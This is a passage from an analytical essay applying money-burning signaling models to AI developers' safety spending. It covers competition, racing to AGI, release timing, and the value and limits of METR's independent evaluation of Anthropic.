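*k* is the share of customers the careless developer keeps for a second year, *s* is the chance a developer survives until then, and *q* is the chance an audit exposes the careless developer before it sells anything. In the running example, this is 100 × 1 × (1 + 0.3) × 1 = 130. The table changes one thing at a time, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

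| Change to the running example | Careless developer's gain | Careful developer's gain | Amount burned | Careful developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 190 | 130 | 60 |
| The market doubles | 260 | 380 | 260 | 120 |
| Running costs take 80 percent of the price | 26 | 38 | 26 | 12 |
| An audit exposes the careless developer half the time | 65 | 190 | 65 | 125 |
| Only half of all developers survive to the second year | 115 | 145 | 115 | 30 |
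| The careless developer keeps 90 customers too | 190 | 190 | No amount works | – |

The last row shows why a large sum is not evidence of a large difference between developers. As the careless developer's renewals rise from 30 toward 90, the careful one has to burn more for a smaller benefit, until the signal fails. In the earlier example of rare accidents, where the developers kept 99 and 97 customers, the careful one would have to burn 197 and would have 2 left.

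The formula leaves out the damage an accident would do to other people. Suppose one AI system writes marketing emails for 1,000 companies and another designs viruses for ten laboratories. If profits per contract and renewal rates are the same as in the running example, the email developer has to burn $1.3 billion to prove it is careful, and the virus developer only $13 million.

Danger affects how much developers spend only if it changes what they stand to gain or lose, for example because customers will pay more for a safe system or victims can sue. Danger often has only a weak effect on developers' own gains and losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

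### Customers who can already judge

Suppose 40 of the 100 customers in the running example can test the systems themselves. They will buy from the careful developer however much money it burns, so it needs to burn money only to convince the other 60. The careless developer's gain falls from 130 to 78 and the careful one's from 190 to 114. An audit is more useful to the careful developer, because it reduces only the careless one's gain.

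When developers choose their own prices, informed customers have a less obvious effect. The single seller in Linnemer's *Price and advertising as signals of quality when some consumers are informed* (2002) burns money only when an intermediate share of customers is informed, and relies on a high price alone when few are. Yehezkel's *Signaling quality in an oligopoly when some consumers are informed* (2008) studies two competing firms and finds almost the reverse. The better firm burns the most when few customers are informed, burns less as their share grows, and uses price alone at an intermediate share.

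The results differ because a competitor has an additional reason to copy a high price. A bad firm that copies one loses its informed customers, who won't pay that much for a bad product. But if both firms charge the same high price, they stop undercutting each other for the uninformed customers, and both profit. When most customers are uninformed, this gain outweighs the loss, so a high price encourages the bad firm to copy it instead of deterring it. The better firm then has to charge less than it normally would and also burn money.

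By Yehezkel's formulas, if every customer could judge quality, the better firm would charge twice as much as its competitor and earn four times the profit. Once two thirds of customers can judge quality, the competitor would gain nothing by copying that price, so the better firm would no longer need to prove its quality.

Neither firm necessarily wants to reach that point. Both earn the most when an intermediate share of customers is informed, and Yehezkel offers this as a reason firms may choose not to tell customers more about their products. A careful AI developer could likewise prefer that some of its customers not test its systems.

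Yehezkel's model seems to fit the leading AI developers better than Linnemer's, because they compete with one another and few of their customers can test for rare dangers. It predicts a lot of wasteful spending in such a market. However, it assumes customers know that one of the two firms is better, while an AI customer may suspect that both are careless.

### Competition and survival

Competition also threatens developers' survival. In the table above, a lower chance of survival reduces the amount burned, because fewer developers remain to collect renewals. Lai and Ng show that a lower chance of survival can also increase the amount burned when firms choose their prices.

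In the earlier worked market, the careful developer charged $6.21 million in the first year and burned $107 million. The amount burned falls to about $62 million if both developers have only a 50 percent chance of surviving to the second year, but rises to about $126 million if the careful developer is sure to survive and only the careless one's chance falls to 50 percent.

This happens because a developer known to be careless still has customers in this market. It sells cheaply to many of them and counts on some renewals. When its chance of survival falls by half, honesty becomes worth $37.5 million less to it, but copying the careful developer at the original price becomes worth only about $32 million less, because a copier has fewer customers to lose. The careless developer therefore gains more from copying than before, and the careful one has to burn more money to prevent it.

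Lai and Ng think these opposing effects may explain why studies of real markets disagree about whether competition increases advertising. They also suggest using changes in firms' death rates as a new test of whether advertising signals quality. If an AI developer cuts its visible safety spending after a strong competitor appears, it may have become less careful. But a careful developer in a signaling market might do the same because it no longer needs to spend as much to be believed.

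### When careless developers are rare

The formula also has no term for how common careless developers are. If only one developer in a hundred is careless, each of the other 99 still has to burn $130 million. Together they burn almost $13 billion to expose one developer that could have gained $130 million by deceiving its customers.

It would be odd for developers to accept this, because both careful and careless ones could earn more if nobody burned money. Customers would still know that a developer picked at random was 99 percent likely to be careful. If they bought 99 contracts from each developer instead of 100, a careful developer would earn about 188, compared with the 60 it keeps after proving that it is careful, and a careless one would earn about 129 instead of nothing.

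Kreps's test, which Milgrom and Roberts use to rule out pooling, also rules it out here. Suppose one developer burns 1.5. A careless developer would be left with at most 130 − 1.5 = 128.5, slightly less than it earns by doing nothing, while a careful one could be left with 188.5, slightly more than it earns by doing nothing. Customers should therefore conclude that this developer is careful.

But the other careful developers would then burn 1.5 too, and customers would assume that a developer that burned nothing was careless. The careless developer would then be willing to burn 1.5 to avoid losing all its sales, so burning 1.5 would no longer show that a developer was careful. The careful developers would have to keep raising the amount until it reached 130. By then they would be much worse off than when nobody burned money, although the first of them burned 1.5 only because it expected to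 gain.

*Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) argues that tests of this kind have problematic logical foundations and proposes a different test, *undefeated equilibrium*. Roughly, when customers see an unexpected action, they should consider another equilibrium in which firms normally take that action, and which firms would be better off there. A careful developer burns 130 in the separating equilibrium but would rather not be in it, so customers have no reason to expect a careful developer to start burning money.

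If customers buy in proportion to the share of careful developers, a careful developer earns more by pooling whenever that share exceeds about 32 percent, because 32 percent of 190 is about 60, which is what it would keep after burning 130. Money-burning is therefore most plausible in markets where customers distrust most sellers. If nine in ten developers were careless, a careful one would earn only 19 by pooling, less than the 60 it would keep by burning money.

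An outsider who sees that no developer is burning money should conclude that all of them are careless if they are in the separating equilibrium, but nothing if they are in the pooling equilibrium. The pooling equilibrium makes more sense as an explanation if she already thought that most of them were careful.

Under other assumptions, the prediction can again depend on the share of good firms. Yehezkel reports that in a model by Daughety and Reinganum, where each of two competitors knows only its own quality, the prices that reveal quality rise with the probability that a firm is good. In Yehezkel's own model, pooling is possible only if the share of informed customers is below a threshold.

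### Who bears the waste

At a fixed price, the careful developer and its shareholders bear the whole cost. Its profit falls from 190 to 60 because careless developers exist, even if none of them tries to deceive anyone. Customers pay the same price and learn which developer is careful. When the developer chooses its price, customers share the cost. In the example market, they paid $6.21 million in the first year, compared with the $5.07 million they would have paid if they could have recognized the careful developer.

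Society may lose less than the developer does, because the fee a developer pays a film star to appear in a commercial is income for the star. If the developer instead ran $130 million worth of pointless computations, it would use up electricity and chips that somebody else could have used. Giving the money to a hospital or to independent safety researchers would prove as much as a commercial of the same cost, provided that the developer got nothing back.

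The developer has to pay before its customers renew, which is a problem for small companies. In the running example, it is still $30 million short at the end of the first year. A careful start-up would need investors or lenders to cover the shortfall, and they may not be able to tell whether it is careful either. If it can't raise the money, it will look the same as a careless developer that chose not to spend.

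### Spending that makes systems safer

Recent economic models of AI safety mostly leave out signaling and assume that safety spending makes systems safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies can pay for additional safety training. The developer may also pay for some, because agencies will pay more for access to a safer model.

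No company in this market has a hidden type. When the agencies do some of the training themselves, the total amount that is profitable for each is

(*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)<sup>1/(1+*β*)</sup>.

In the formula, *b* is the penalty for accidents, *λ* is the cost of a unit of training data, and *β* describes how quickly more data reduces accidents. *A* is how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, and it grows in proportion to the market. If *β* is 1, the formula is a square root, so doubling either the market or the penalty raises safety spending by about 41 percent.

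The table compares this with burned money in the running example.

| What changes | Burned money | Useful safety training |
|---|---|---|
| The market doubles | Doubles | Rises by about 41 percent |
| The penalty for accidents doubles | Stays the same, or falls if the careless developer expects more accidents | Rises by about 41 percent |
| Outside checks get stricter | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
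| Customers find out how careful the developer is | Stops | Continues |
| Outsiders can no longer see the spending | Stops | Continues |

The last row offers the clearest test. A developer has no reason to burn money in secret, so if an evaluator found large safety programs that the developer had never publicized, they must have had some other purpose. If the developer instead abandoned its safety programs whenever journalists lost interest, that would suggest it was paying for publicity. Researchers would need internal records to check either possibility, since published accounts don't separate safety spending from other research.

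Tsoy also finds that the developer may spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer pays for all of its own safety training, but it has to bargain over access fees, so it collects only part of the benefit to the agencies. Low spending might therefore reflect a weak bargaining position rather than carelessness. The model covers everyday faults such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophes.

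#### Racing and waiting

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more companies compete, each devotes a smaller share to safety. In a large enough market, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

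If a company in this model cut its safety budget, an outsider would learn how fierce the race was, but not whether the company was more careless than its competitors. The model also implies that if one company can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. So although safety spending must be visible to work as a signal, a developer might publicize its budget mainly to influence other developers rather than to impress customers.

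Delays are just as ambiguous, because a developer that holds its system back could be careful or could be waiting to learn from a competitor's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two developers that can each release a system immediately or test it privately first. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the developer pays for only part of the harm. When the danger is fairly low, both developers may release too early. When it is higher, each may wait for the other to go first, because the two systems are similar and an accident with one would show what is wrong with both.

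In these models, unlike the money-burning ones, developers respond directly to the size of the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two companies that can either race or keep pace with slowly improving safety research. Higher risk and faster progress in safety research both make them more willing to slow down. A leading company may pause and let the other catch up if safety research is not far behind, but races forever if it is far behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, in related research, companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide how capable their systems are. An inspector could help with that, and might also make wasteful spending unnecessary.

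### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions instead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

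Such a check can cost far less than burning money. In November METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, and included about fifteen staff interviews. Even at $1 million per person per year, the labor would have cost about $530,000, less than half a percent of the $130 million in the running example. Anthropic also has to give up some of its employees' time and risk leaking its secrets.

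METR also learned things that no amount of burned money could have revealed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close the pace was to doubling.

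A check can reduce wasteful spending only if a careless developer has reason to fear it. METR has criticized Anthropic in public. METR (2026) found in a May review that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

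That review appeared almost four months after the date it covered, and late checks deter much less. The audit in the first table halved the amount burned because it came before the careless developer's first sale. If the same audit comes after the first year's contracts, the careless developer keeps the 100 it has already earned and risks only its 30 in renewals, so the amount burned falls only to 115.

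#### Trusting the inspector

Outsiders can't repeat most of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers know how much they have to take on METR's word.

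An earlier review had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If a developer has a veto, outsiders can't tell whether a review is missing because nobody did one or because the developer didn't like the result.

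In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, but friendship can influence an inspector just as money can. Suppose METR would discover a careless developer 80 percent of the time, but its ties or the developer's pressure kept half of those discoveries from becoming public before any sale. Its chance of exposing the developer in time would be 40 percent, and a careful developer would still have to burn 78.

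Access alone also does little to distinguish one developer from another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. An outsider comparing the four would learn more from what METR found at each company and what it was free to publish. If one of them later ended METR's access just before a critical report was due, that would be a good reason to suspect that company in particular.
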